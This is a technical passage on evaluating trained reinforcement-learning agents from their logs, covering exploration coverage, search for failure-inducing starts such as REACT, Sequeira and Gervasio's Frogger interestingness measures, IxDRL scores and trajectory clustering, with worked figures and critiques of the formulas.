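The temporary reward is the slope of the entropy, −ln(p + σ) − p/(p + σ). The small constant σ keeps the reward finite for states with no visits. Suppose a collection of policies spends 50, 30, 15, 5 and 0 per cent of its time in five states. With σ = 0.01, the rewards are −0.31, 0.20, 0.90, 1.98 and 4.61, so the next policy will go to the unvisited state if it can. If it spends all its time there and gets a weight of 0.1, the shares become 45, 27, 13.5, 4.5 and 10 per cent, and the effective number of states rises from 3.13 to 3.87.

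The algorithm keeps whole policies because averaging two policies action by action can produce a less even distribution than the two had on average. Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection of policies eventually comes as close as desired to the highest possible entropy. For 1,296 states and an entropy within 0.1 of the maximum, their formula gives about 340 million rounds, which is enough for any task of this size. A particular task may need far fewer.

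Entropy can also be high when a few states are rarely or never visited. Hazan and colleagues mention the alternative of minimising the average of ln(1/p(s)) over all states, weighted equally. A single unvisited state makes this average infinite, so minimising it is closer to the goal of visiting every state.

Each round requires fresh runs to estimate the state distribution, which takes a lot of computation. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs with an algorithm called EVE, which computes the policy from eigenvectors. In deterministic grid worlds, EVE explored competitively with methods that need the runs. According to *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), methods for continuous states estimate a state's novelty from prediction errors or state entropy instead of visit counts.

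For a team of agents, one must also choose between seeking variety in each agent's own observations and in the team's joint observations, a distinction made in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026). For example, two robots could each visit all ten rooms of a building without ever being in the same room at the same time. Each robot's coverage would be complete, but the team would have missed at least 10 of the 100 possible combinations of rooms.

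Even complete coverage of the states can leave out what the agent most needs to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a starting state and two end states. From the start, the action "random" leads to either end state with equal probability. The action "test" always leads to the same one, but which one depends on a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know, so a single test would reveal this fact. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing produces an entropy of 0.33, while the random action produces 0.95. An agent that maximises entropy therefore always chooses the random action and learns nothing about the fact.

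The example allows no restarts, but most training does. Even so, a log of many such runs would show visits to all three states and no use of the informative action. A coverage goal for training should therefore count visits to state-action pairs, n(s, a), as well as to states.

### Searching for weak spots in tests

If one starting state in 1,000 leads to a failure, an overseer who picks starting states at random needs to try about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. A search can be quicker, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

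*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes several such searches. STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, optimises whole episodes to expose faults and trains models to predict failures. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, varies the initial conditions to test how sensitive a policy is to them. Tappler and colleagues looked for interesting trajectories using genetic algorithms, which combine and alter promising candidates over many generations.

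A search is designed to favour unusual runs, so the share of its runs that fail is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate don't apply to its results, because each run depends on earlier ones. An overseer who wants both a failure rate and a list of weaknesses needs a random sample of episodes as well as the search.

### REACT

Most of these searches look for failures. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, look for a small set of runs that differ as much as possible, so that a person can watch them all and get an overall impression of the policy. The policy stays fixed, and a genetic algorithm changes only where each run starts:

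1. It draws ten starting states at random and writes each one as a string of bits.
2. It runs the policy from each start, records the trajectory and gives it a score.
3. It picks high-scoring starts as parents, joins part of one parent's string to part of another's, and also flips single bits in some of the strings.
4. It runs the policy from the new starts, keeps the ten best of the old and new ones, and repeats the process for 40 generations.

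The score combines three quantities. Global diversity is the average distance between a trajectory and the most similar other trajectory, divided by the greatest possible distance. Local diversity is the share of all positions that the trajectory visits. Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. The algorithm treats local diversity and certainty as the coordinates of a point, finds the nearest point from another trajectory, and adds the distance between the two points to global diversity.

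For example, suppose a run has a global diversity of 0.24 and visits 35 per cent of the positions with an average certainty of 0.70. If the nearest other run visits 20 per cent with a certainty of 0.90, the distance between them is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25, and the score is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. Altmann and colleagues say they are interested in runs with low certainty, but the score increases with any difference, so a very confident run among ten hesitant ones would also score well.

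They first tested the method on two 11-by-11 grids, one empty and one with holes. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the target and lost 1 for each step. In training, the policies had always started from the same cell, and from there they reached the target with a return of 34 on the empty grid and 36 on the grid with holes. On both grids, the evolved starts produced a wider range of returns than ten random starts. Some runs from the evolved starts never reached the target on the empty grid, and some ended in a hole on the other grid. The 2025 extension adds that random starts sometimes missed the cells from which the agent stood still.

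The comparison favours REACT, because the random starts it was compared with were its own first generation. With these settings, REACT's 40 generations take roughly 500 runs, while the random sample takes 10. A fairer test would have drawn 500 starts at random and kept the ten most varied. The grids also have at most 81 possible starting cells, so an overseer could try them all.

FetchReach is a harder test, in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a target and loses a point for every time step it spends too far away. In the 2024 experiments, policies trained for longer did slightly better under the training conditions, and testing from random starts revealed no informative difference between policies. With the evolved starts, the longer-trained policies had more varied returns and a lower median, which Altmann and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

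The 2025 extension compared the methods by fidelity, a number calculated from how far the returns of the selected runs lie from an average. Fidelity therefore measures how varied the outcomes are, not whether someone who watches the runs can predict what the policy will do elsewhere. The table gives the average results, including those of a search that used fidelity as its score.

| Task and length of training (steps) | REACT | Search for fidelity | Random starts |
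|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, 35,000 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT did best on both grids and with the least trained robot arm. With the two better-trained arms, it did no better than random starts. Yet a search is most needed with the arms, because the gripper's position takes 27 bits, which allows about 134 million starts, far too many to try one by one. Altmann and colleagues point out that REACT's runs still covered a wider part of the space around the most trained arm.

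They also removed parts of the score to see which ones mattered. Global diversity alone did slightly better than the full score on the empty grid and slightly worse on the grid with holes. Local diversity alone and certainty alone gave values near zero on the grid with holes, so most of the benefit on that grid seems to come from keeping the trajectories far apart. Neither paper tested whether the selected runs help people judge a policy.

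The most trained arm's policy reached the target from a wide range of starts, which left little variety to find and may explain its low values. A search that overlooks a rare weakness would also give a low value. An overseer can find out how much a search misses by running it on an agent with a known fault, such as the fear-water agent.

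## What do transitions, actions and values reveal?

Besides how often an agent visited each state, the log records what it did there, what happened next and how much reward it expected. Sequeira and Gervasio use these records to measure how predictable the task and the agent are, then combine these measures to find the states that the agent seems to be heading for.

### Transition certainty

Transition certainty is how predictable the next state is after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The framework measures it by the evenness of the estimated probabilities of the next states, so low evenness means high certainty. Sequeira and Gervasio call a transition certain if its evenness is at most 0.03 and uncertain if it is at least 0.9.

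Here N, the number of outcomes in the evenness formula, is presumably the number of different observations that followed the action. It cannot be the 1,296 possible observations, because an evenness of 0.9 would then require an effective number of at least 633 next observations, and no agent met more than 390 in total. If N counts only the observations that followed the action, an even split scores 1 whether it is between two outcomes or among twenty, and only the effective number of next states would distinguish them.

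With two possible outcomes, a transition counts as certain if the rarer one occurs at most about 0.3 per cent of the time, and as uncertain if it occurs at least 32 per cent of the time. A jump onto a log that ends in the river 5 per cent of the time has an evenness of 0.29, so it counts as neither. A harmless step on the grass has an evenness of 1 if a car comes into view half the time, so it counts as uncertain. Evenness therefore measures how unpredictable a transition is, which can differ from how dangerous it is.

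Evenness is also unreliable for actions the agent has seldom tried. After one try, the log has only one outcome, so the action looks perfectly predictable. After two tries with different outcomes, its evenness is 1. An overseer should set a minimum number of tries before interpreting the figure.

In Frogger, the analysis found 25 certain and 9 uncertain transitions for the optimized agent, 26 and 20 for the high-vision agent, and 3 and 5 for the fear-water agent. The fear-water agent therefore has the fewest uncertain transitions, although Sequeira and Gervasio write that the optimized agent has fewer than the others. The fear-water agent also met far fewer observations. If each agent tried all four actions in every observation it met, uncertain transitions make up about 0.6 per cent of the total for both the optimized and the fear-water agent, and 1.3 per cent for the high-vision agent.

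### Real chance and limited sight

A transition can look uncertain because the environment is random or because the agent sees too little of it. Frogger's moves are deterministic, and the only randomness that Sequeira and Gervasio describe is in the timing of the floating logs. So most of the uncertainty probably comes from what the agents cannot see, such as a car's speed or exact distance.

For example, the high-vision agent's uncertain transitions occur when it moves north near the left border of the road and sees nothing to the north. Most cars drive from left to right, so a car can enter the lane above from beyond the edge of the screen, where even this agent cannot see it.

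Suppose an agent sees a car to the north and steps east. The car is near half the time and far away the other half. After the step, the agent still sees the car in 90 per cent of the near cases and 10 per cent of the far ones. The agent's observation doesn't include the distance, so the log shows a 50:50 split between seeing the car and not seeing it, with an evenness of 1. If the distance were known, the evenness would be 0.47 in both cases. Chance therefore accounts for 0.47 of the uncertainty, and the missing distance accounts for the other 0.53.

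The same division works in general:

H(next observation | observation, action) = H(next observation | full state, action) + I

Here I is the information that the hidden part of the state carries about the next observation. The overseer can estimate both parts of the uncertainty, because the simulator knows the full state even if the agent doesn't. One way is to save a full state, restart from it many times with different random numbers, and take the same action each time. If the next observation is always the same, the uncertainty came from the agent's limited sight. Better sensors or a memory of earlier observations might reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty due to real chance.

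### Reward outliers

A reward outlier is a state and action whose average reward is unusually high or low:

|R̂(s, a) − r̄| > λσ

Here r̄ is the average reward over all pairs of states and actions, σ is the standard deviation, and λ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. With λ = 2.5, the optimized agent had 9 outliers, the high-vision agent had 7 and the fear-water agent had 2.

One very large reward can keep this test from finding dangers. Suppose a log contains 1,000 pairs, of which 980 are ordinary moves with a reward of −1, 10 reach a lilypad with a reward of 4,999, and 10 always kill the frog, with a reward of −201. The average is 47 and the standard deviation about 498, so an outlier has to differ from the average by more than 1,245. The test finds the lilypad jumps but misses the fatal moves, which differ from the average by only 248. An overseer can avoid this by listing the pairs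 with the lowest rewards separately.

Sequeira and Gervasio also run the test on single features, because the effect of one feature, such as a lilypad to the north, can be missed when it is spread over many observations. When they apply the test to Q-values instead of rewards, with λ = 2, they find 8, 9 and 2 value outliers for the three agents. These outliers show which situations and objects an agent expects to lead to reward later, even if they bring none immediately.

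### Execution certainty

Execution certainty is how concentrated the agent's actions are in a given state. The framework measures it by the evenness of the shares n(s, a)/n(s), with N = 4 because Frogger has four actions.

An agent that goes north 80 per cent of the time, east 10 per cent and west 10 per cent has an evenness of 0.46. The framework classes a state as certain if its evenness is 0.1 or below, and as uncertain if it is 0.85 or above. An agent choosing between two actions has an evenness of 0.1 if it takes the less common one about 3 per cent of the time. At 0.85 or above, the effective number of actions is at least 3.2. The percentages in the table are recalculated from the counts.

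| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with certain choices | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of observations met | 9.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Observations with uncertain choices | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Share of observations met | 2.3% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

The optimized agent is mostly certain on the river and least certain on the road when cars trap the frog near a border. The fear-water agent is certain only about when to avoid cars and very uncertain on logs.

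This last finding may reflect training more than the finished policy. The fear-water agent soon stopped jumping onto logs, so nearly all its choices on logs must date from training, when they were more random. The agents picked each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). At the starting temperature of about 20, an action with a Q-value 20 points above another's was 2.7 times as likely. At the test temperature of 0.05, a one-point advantage made it almost 500 million times as likely. The fear-water agent would therefore probably take the same action every time if a test started it on a log, and that action could be a bad one.

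Uncertain choices can also be harmless. An agent that divides its choices between two actions loses almost nothing if they are worth 3,000 and 2,999, but a lot if they are worth 3,000 and 400. Comparing the actions' Q-values distinguishes these cases, provided the Q-values are accurate.

### Prediction errors

The average prediction error across all states and actions is 270 for the optimized agent, 196 for the high-vision agent and 30 for the fear-water agent. The optimized agent, which plays best, has the largest errors. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the extreme situations it met while learning, in which the right action earned a very high reward and the wrong one a very low reward.

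The size of the errors also depends on the scale of the values. The errors are in game points, so an agent that earns fewer points tends to have smaller errors. An error of 30 on a true value of 100 is proportionally larger than an error of 270 on a true value of 5,000.

Averaging over the whole of training creates a further problem. After each step, Q-learning corrects the Q-value by a fraction α of the error. If α stays the same, the corrections over n visits add up to the total change in the Q-value, so

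average error = (final Q − initial Q) / (αn)

The average signed error over training measures how far a Q-value moved, and is a poor guide to how accurate it is now. Suppose a Q-value ends at 3,000 after 200 visits, with α = 0.1. The average error is −100 if it started at 5,000 and +150 if it started at 0, but the final estimate is equally accurate in both cases.

The reported figures also appear inconsistent with the formula. The fear-water agent's Q-values started at zero, and Sequeira and Gervasio write that the penalty for drowning prevents it from reaching any lilypad. If so, all its rewards were negative and its Q-values could only fall. Its signed errors in training should therefore average less than zero, but the reported average is +30. Their program may have averaged the absolute values of the errors, although their printed formula keeps the sign. The average size of the errors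 in test games would be more useful for judging a finished agent.

The analysis also lists prediction outliers, the states and actions with unusually large or small average errors. There are 12 for the optimized agent, 27 for the high-vision agent and 6 for the fear-water agent. The high-vision agent's large number is consistent with its poor observations. When a near car and a distant car look the same, the agent has to use one Q-value for both, which will often be wrong for each, and more training would not correct the error.

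### Local maxima and minima

To find what an agent is aiming for, the framework compares the value of each state with the values of the states that can follow it. Let T(s) be the set of all states that the log shows following s, after any action. Then s is a local maximum if

V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s),

and a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s). From a local maximum, no recorded move leads to anything the agent values more, so Sequeira and Gervasio read maxima as preferences or goals that the agent has learned. They read minima as situations it wants to avoid.

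| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local maxima | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Likely sequences | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| Contradictory values | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Contradictory goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The optimized agent's maxima are situations in which the frog is on a log with a lilypad to the north. The maximum comes just before the frog reaches the lilypad because the agent receives the reward when the frog jumps, and a new frog then starts at the bottom of the screen.

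The equation for Q-values explains why large rewards produce maxima. If the values are exact and the best action always leads to the same next state s′, then V(s) = r + γV(s′). For s to be a maximum, V(s) must be at least V(s′), which requires

r ≥ (1 − γ)V(s′)

With γ = 0.95 and V(s′) = 3,000, a state can be a local maximum only if the immediate reward is at least 150. A jump onto a lilypad earns well over that, but an ordinary move earns −1. So if an agent's values are positive and accurate, a local maximum marks a state where it is about to collect a large reward. The agent need not be reaching its final goal. Sequeira and Gervasio give the example of the game Asteroids, where destroying an asteroid may be a local maximum even though more asteroids will soon appear.

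The interpretation of minima is weaker. The optimized agent's minima are the bottom corners of the screen and the restart states, where a new frog appears after the previous one has died or reached a lilypad. The agent therefore arrives at a minimum every time it succeeds. A low value in a restart state means that the next reward is far off, not that the agent tries to avoid the state.

The framework has a separate measure for risky states. For each action, it takes the absolute difference in value between the current state and each possible next state, then computes the variance of these differences. A state's score is the average variance over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. If a jump from a state worth 3,000 leads to a state worth 3,300 or one worth 700, the differences are 300 and 2,300, so the variance is large. But if the next states are worth 5,000 and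 1,000, both differences are 2,000 and the variance is zero, even though the two outcomes are further apart. Using signed differences, +2,000 and −2,000, would fix this.

### The most likely sequence from a minimum to a maximum

To show how the agent reaches the maxima, the framework looks for the most likely route from a minimum to a maximum. This route serves as a short example of the agent's strategy. The framework treats the states as points in a network and the recorded transitions as links between them. The probability of a link is the probability that the agent chooses the action, multiplied by the probability that the action leads to the next state. If the agent jumps north 80 per cent of the time and 95 per cent of those jumps land on the log, the link has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

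The probability of a route is the product of its links' probabilities, so links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Sequeira and Gervasio's printed formula adds the probabilities instead, which gives 2.2, too large to be a probability. A sum also favours long routes, since every extra link increases it. A route with two links of 0.7 is more likely, at 0.49, but its sum is only 1.4. The sum sign is probably a misprint, because Sequeira and Gervasio describe the result as the most likely path.

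They find the route with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. The algorithm adds up lengths, so each probability p first has to become a length, −ln p. The lengths of the three links above are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to 1.022, and exp(−1.022) = 0.36. The shortest route is then the most likely one. The search proceeds as follows:

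1. Give the starting state a distance of 0 and every other state an infinite distance.
2. Pick the state with the smallest distance among those not yet finished, and mark it as finished.
3. For each link out of that state, add the link's length to the state's distance. If the total is smaller than the next state's current distance, replace that distance.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the search has finished the target state.

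This works because −ln p is never negative, so a detour through further states cannot shorten a route that the search has already finished.

If there are several maxima, the framework multiplies each one's value by the probability of the route to it and chooses the one with the highest score. A maximum worth 5,000 with a probability of 0.36 scores 1,800 and beats one worth 3,000 with a probability of 0.49, which scores 1,470. When values are negative, the rule wrongly favours less likely routes. If two maxima are each worth −50 and the agent reaches one with a probability of 0.5 and the other with a probability of 0.01, their scores are −25 and −0.5, so the framework chooses the route that the agent hardly ever takes. This could affect the fear-water agent, whose values should all be zero or less if it never reached a lilypad.

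Even the most likely route may be rare. A route of twenty transitions, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12. The route may also never have occurred, because the algorithm joins transitions from different episodes. Suppose an agent reaches observation M equally often from A and from B, and always goes on to C if it came from A and to D if it came from B. The probability of going from M to C, estimated from the log, is 0.5, so the route from B through M to C looks plausible although it never happens. An overseer can check by searching the log for an episode that contains the whole route.

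The optimized agent has 28 sequences, which Sequeira and Gervasio take as a first sign that it understood the task better than the others. It also has 4 minima and 7 maxima, which give 28 pairs of one minimum and one maximum. The fear-water agent has 2 minima and 3 maxima, which give 6 pairs, and it has 6 sequences. For these two agents, the number of sequences may add no information beyond the numbers of minima and maxima. The high-vision agent has 8 sequences but only 6 pairs, so the program must have counted sequences in some other way, at least for that agent.

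### Contradictory values

The framework also looks for states in which the agent might surprise an observer who knows only the immediate rewards. It converts the Q-values of the actions in a state into shares that add up to 1, does the same with their average rewards, and compares the two sets of shares by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P for the value shares, R for the reward shares and M for the average of the two, the divergence is

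JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ R log₂(R/M)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

In the earlier example, the jump north onto a log has an average reward of −11. Suppose the other three actions each have an average reward of −1, and the Q-values are 3,000 for north, 2,800 for east and west, and 2,700 for south. Shares cannot be negative, so the analyst might first subtract the lowest figure in each set from every figure in that set, then divide the results by their total. The value shares are then 0.6 for north, 0.2 for east and west, and 0 for south, while the reward shares are 0 for north and a third for each of the others. The divergence is 0.49, of which the jump north contributes 0.30, so the jump is the action that needs explaining. It has a high value despite its low reward because it leads towards a lilypad.

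The result depends heavily on how the analyst computes the shares. Dividing the Q-values by their sum makes all the value shares close to a quarter and lowers the divergence to 0.15. Sequeira and Gervasio say only that they normalise the values and rewards.

They found 8 contradictory values for the optimized agent, 7 for the high-vision agent and 1 for the fear-water agent. Any agent that has learned to accept a small loss now for a large reward later will produce such contradictions, so a high count is not a sign of a fault. The fear-water agent, which has the fewest, plays this game worst.

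### The fear-water agent's unexpected goals

A contradictory goal is a local maximum that is not on the designer's list of intended goals. In Frogger, the intended goals are the observations with a lilypad to the north. The fear-water agent's three maxima are all contradictory goals, while the optimized and high-vision agents have none.

Sequeira and Gervasio describe the state with the highest value. The agent has water to the north, a car to the south, nothing to the east and the edge of the screen to the west, so it is at the left end of the grass strip between the road and the river. This fits its usual behaviour, which is to cross the road on the right as far as the top lane, then move left to avoid the cars.

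The comparison shows, without anyone having to watch the agent play, that something is wrong with what it learned. Its test results had already shown that it never finishes a level. The maxima also show where it goes instead, but not whether the cause is the excessive penalty for drowning or the low initial Q-values.

An agent can pass the check and still play badly. The high-vision agent has no unexpected goals, yet it lost most of its lives to the move limit. It values the right situations but often doesn't reach them in time. The check can also raise false alarms, because a designer may leave out a useful intermediate goal, such as a safe place to wait for a gap in the traffic.

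### When does a high value indicate a goal?

The later toolkit *IxDRL* also interprets a maximal value as a sign that the agent is near its goals. This is sound for the optimized agent, whose maxima come just before a large reward, but doubtful for the fear-water agent. If that agent never reached a lilypad, none of its values can be above zero, and its maxima mark only the least bad states it has encountered.

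Discounting can create such maxima without any reward. Suppose a death brings a penalty of 201 points and nothing happens afterwards. With γ = 0.95, a state one move from an unavoidable death has a value of −201, a state two moves away −192, and a state three moves away −183. The value is highest where death is furthest off, so a maximum may mark the place where the agent can delay a punishment longest. The agent may head for that place even though it isn't a goal in the usual sense.

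A high value can also come from a lack of experience. V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state, so one overestimated action can raise it. If the fear-water agent has never tried an action in a rarely visited observation, that action keeps its initial Q-value of 0, and the observation ranks at least as high as every observation the agent has visited often. In the other two agents, an untried action keeps its initial value of 5,000. Before calling a maximum a goal, the overseer should therefore check how often the agent took the highest-valued action in that state.

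The overseer can also use the log to test the accuracy of V(s) more directly, by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each visit to the state in the test games and comparing the average total with V(s). If V(s) is 5,000 but the agent collected an average of 1,200 over several hundred visits, the estimate is wrong and the maximum may be an artefact. The limit of 300 time steps cuts off later rewards in some games, so the overseer should leave out visits near the end of those games.

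Missing transitions can produce false maxima even if every value is correct. Suppose a state is worth 5,900. If the log contains only moves from it to states worth 5,600 and 5,500, the state counts as a maximum. If a longer log includes a single move to a state worth 6,300, the original state is no longer a maximum, even if that move happens once in 10,000 visits. With the values fixed, additional transitions can only remove a state from the list of maxima or minima. A state with no recorded successor, such as the last one in a log, automatically meets both definitions and should not count as either.

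The overseer can test a suspected maximum by starting the simulation in that state and trying every action several times, including those the agent avoids. The overseer can then start the agent in nearby states to see whether it moves towards the supposed goal. For example, the fear-water agent could be started in the middle and at the right end of the grass strip, with no cars close by. If it still went to the left end, it would be less likely that it takes its usual route to avoid traffic.

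## What replaces counting when states rarely repeat?

The counts in the previous sections require states to recur, but they rarely do when an agent observes images or continuous measurements. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, agents usually observe the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, and a change in any of them produces a new state.

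If every state in a log occurs exactly once, the counting formulas still produce figures, but they are uninformative. The evenness of the visits is 1. Each state has one recorded action and one recorded successor, so every choice and every transition looks certain. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next state will be new is 100 per cent. Dividing each measurement into bins helps only if there are few measurements. A simulated hopping robot with 11 measurements and ten bins for each has 100 billion possible states.

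When states rarely repeat, an overseer can read the agent's estimates from its neural networks at every step, which works even if no state ever recurs. The overseer can also group similar states into regions and count those instead.

### Seven scores from the agent's networks

*IxDRL* uses the first approach. The toolkit runs a trained agent many times, records its networks' outputs at each time step, and converts them into up to seven scores, each meant to lie between −1 and 1.

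| Score | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V̄ − 1 | Value function |
| Confidence | 1 − 2J | Action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | sin(arctan(100 × change in V̄ per step)) | Value function |
| Incongruity | (r + γV(s) − V(previous s)) / range of rewards | Value function and rewards |
| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 | Action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | 1 − 4 × (distance of D from 0.5), averaged over actions | Probabilities of different returns |
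| Familiarity | 1 − 2 × (average disagreement between models) | Several models of the environment |

V̄ is the value V(s), rescaled so that the lowest value in the log is 0 and the highest is 1. J measures how even the action probabilities are. N is the number of actions, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities. D measures the spread of an action's possible returns.

The type of learning algorithm determines which scores are available. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the action probabilities directly, so they supply confidence and riskiness. Value-based algorithms supply V or Q, and actor-critic algorithms supply both values and action probabilities. Distributional algorithms learn the probability of each possible return rather than only the average return, so they also supply stochasticity. Model-based algorithms learn to predict the next state and reward, and familiarity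 requires several such models.

The value score shows how good the agent's prospects are compared with the rest of its log. If the values range from 0 to 5,000, a state worth 3,000 scores 0.2. Each agent has its own scale, so a high average does not show that the agent is competent. An agent that always fails can still spend most of its time near the top of its own range.

Goal conduciveness measures how fast the prospects are changing, estimated from the latest three values. A steady rise of 1 per cent of the range per step scores 0.71, and a fall of 5 per cent per step scores −0.98. A sudden fall can indicate an event the agent did not expect.

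Incongruity is the prediction error from the previous sections, divided by the range of rewards. The result can still be below −1 or above 1. If rewards range from 0 to 3 and a robot's fall reduces its expected return from 150 to 0, the score is −50.

Stochasticity should show how much the result of an action can vary when the agent repeats it in the same state. For each action, the network gives the probabilities of K possible returns, in order from lowest to highest. The dispersion is

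D = 2 Σ d / (K − 1),

where d, for each return, is the probability of getting that return or a lower one, or 1 minus that probability if this is smaller. D is 0 if one return is certain, and 1 if the lowest and the highest return are equally likely. But the score peaks at D = 0.5 and is −1 at both ends. By the printed formula, a jump with an even chance of the best and the worst possible return therefore scores the same as a jump with a certain result. An even spread over 51 returns scores 0.96. An overseer can avoid the problem by using D itself.

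When states rarely repeat, familiarity can be measured by how closely several models agree in predicting the next state. Each model is trained on a different sample of the agent's experience, and their predictions tend to differ where the agent has little experience. Identical predictions give a familiarity score of 1, and an average distance of 0.1 between predictions gives 0.8. The models can agree on a wrong prediction because their samples come from the same store of experience.

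The toolkit computes the scores from data up to the current step, so that it could also run while the agent is acting. The scaling of V̄ is an exception because it uses the lowest and highest values in the whole log. A live version would have to take that range from earlier runs.

### Confidence and riskiness in one state

Suppose an agent gives its four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 and its maximum is ln 4 = 1.39, so the evenness is 0.68. Confidence is then 1 − 2 × 0.68, or about −0.36, and riskiness is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2.

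The negative confidence could mislead an overseer, because this agent clearly prefers one action, taking it seven times as often as any other. With four actions, if the other three are equally likely, the favourite needs a probability of about 0.81 for confidence to reach zero. The riskiness reflects the favourite's lead of 60 percentage points over the runner-up. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, confidence would rise to 0.12 and riskiness would fall to −0.2. An overseer can therefore use the two measures together to distinguish an agent that hesitates between two actions from one that has a favourite and sometimes tries all the others.

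Neither number measures how harmful the less likely actions would be, and nor does the evenness of the Frogger agents' choices. If the other three actions lead off a cliff, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of falling each time it is in this state, unless the deployed version always takes the most probable action.

"Riskiness" is a misleading name for this formula. *IxDRL* describes the score as the effect of the worst case, and for agents with Q-values it recommends the gap between the best and worst actions. The version for action probabilities instead compares the two most likely actions. It gives the lowest possible riskiness, −1, to an agent that has two safe actions with a probability of 0.5 each and two fatal actions with a probability of 0.

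### Three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the scores on three agents and recorded 1,000 test runs of each. They did not train the agents as fully as possible, because they wanted them to differ in competence.

- Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, which moves forward by hopping. The agent sets the torque on three joints. It learned several models of the environment, so all seven scores were available. It performed very well, with a mean return of 3,415.
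- The Breakout agent learned by a distributional algorithm from two million time steps. Familiarity was not available. It scored 110 points per run on average, with a standard deviation of 143, and often failed to hit the last few bricks.
- The StarCraft II agent commands a small army and has to destroy an enemy headquarters. It can first capture a factory, which brings tanks, or a starport, which brings aircraft. The aircraft can fly over obstacles, and the headquarters has no defence against them. An actor-critic algorithm supplied five of the seven scores. The agent destroyed the headquarters in 36 per cent of runs, lost its whole army in 25 per cent and ran out of time in 39 per cent.

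The Hopper agent had a mean confidence of −0.8, while the much less successful StarCraft II agent averaged about 0. Low confidence is therefore poor evidence of low competence across tasks. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that trained the Hopper policy, may partly explain the Hopper agent's low confidence, because it rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

Changes in confidence within a task were easier to interpret. The Hopper agent's confidence about the foot joint rose and fell with each hop, peaking at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and reaching its lowest point in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. The StarCraft II agent was confident with its aircraft but not with its tanks, a difference that its overall success rate could not show.

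### Clustering trajectories by their scores

An overseer cannot watch 1,000 runs, but could watch a few from each group of similar ones. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formed such groups from the StarCraft II runs, using only the scores:

1. They measured the distance between every two trajectories by dynamic time warping, which can match one step of a trajectory with several steps of another. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 have a distance of zero, because they go through the same phases at different speeds.
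2. They treated each trajectory as its own cluster, then repeatedly merged the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters was that between their two most dissimilar members.
3. They chose the number of clusters by the silhouette coefficient. For each trajectory, this compares a, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so values near 1 mean well-separated clusters.

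The best result had eight clusters, but one contained a single run, so the analysis used the second-best result, which had seven. In the table, marines and marauders are the two kinds of infantry the agent may start with.

| Main events | Value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander around | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack an undefended headquarters, or die attacking a side target | −0.39 | 0.31 |
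| Marines win tanks, then die attacking the other side target | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines win aircraft, which destroy the headquarters | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all marines die (three runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines take both side targets, win tanks, then wander around | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The three clusters with tanks have the lowest values and the lowest confidence, and in each the agent ends up with tanks that it has not learned to use. An overseer could investigate this specific weakness. The third cluster is less useful because runs with similar scores can have very different outcomes, and it mixes attacks on an undefended headquarters with attacks in which the marines died.

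For Breakout, where a run lasts until the agent loses a life, run lengths varied too much for this method, so *IxDRL* averaged each score over the run before measuring distances.

| Runs | Mean lives left | Mean points | Mean time steps | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 | Early in the game, good progress |
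| 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 | Ball gets behind the wall and destroys it from above |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 | Late in the game, few bricks left |
| 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 | Agent misses a ball deflected on the right |

In the third and fifth clusters, points and length have a standard deviation of zero. The 70 runs in one cluster all followed one course and the 63 in the other all followed another, so 133 of the 1,000 runs seem to contain only two different trajectories. A failure rate calculated as if all 1,000 runs were independent would look more precise than it is.

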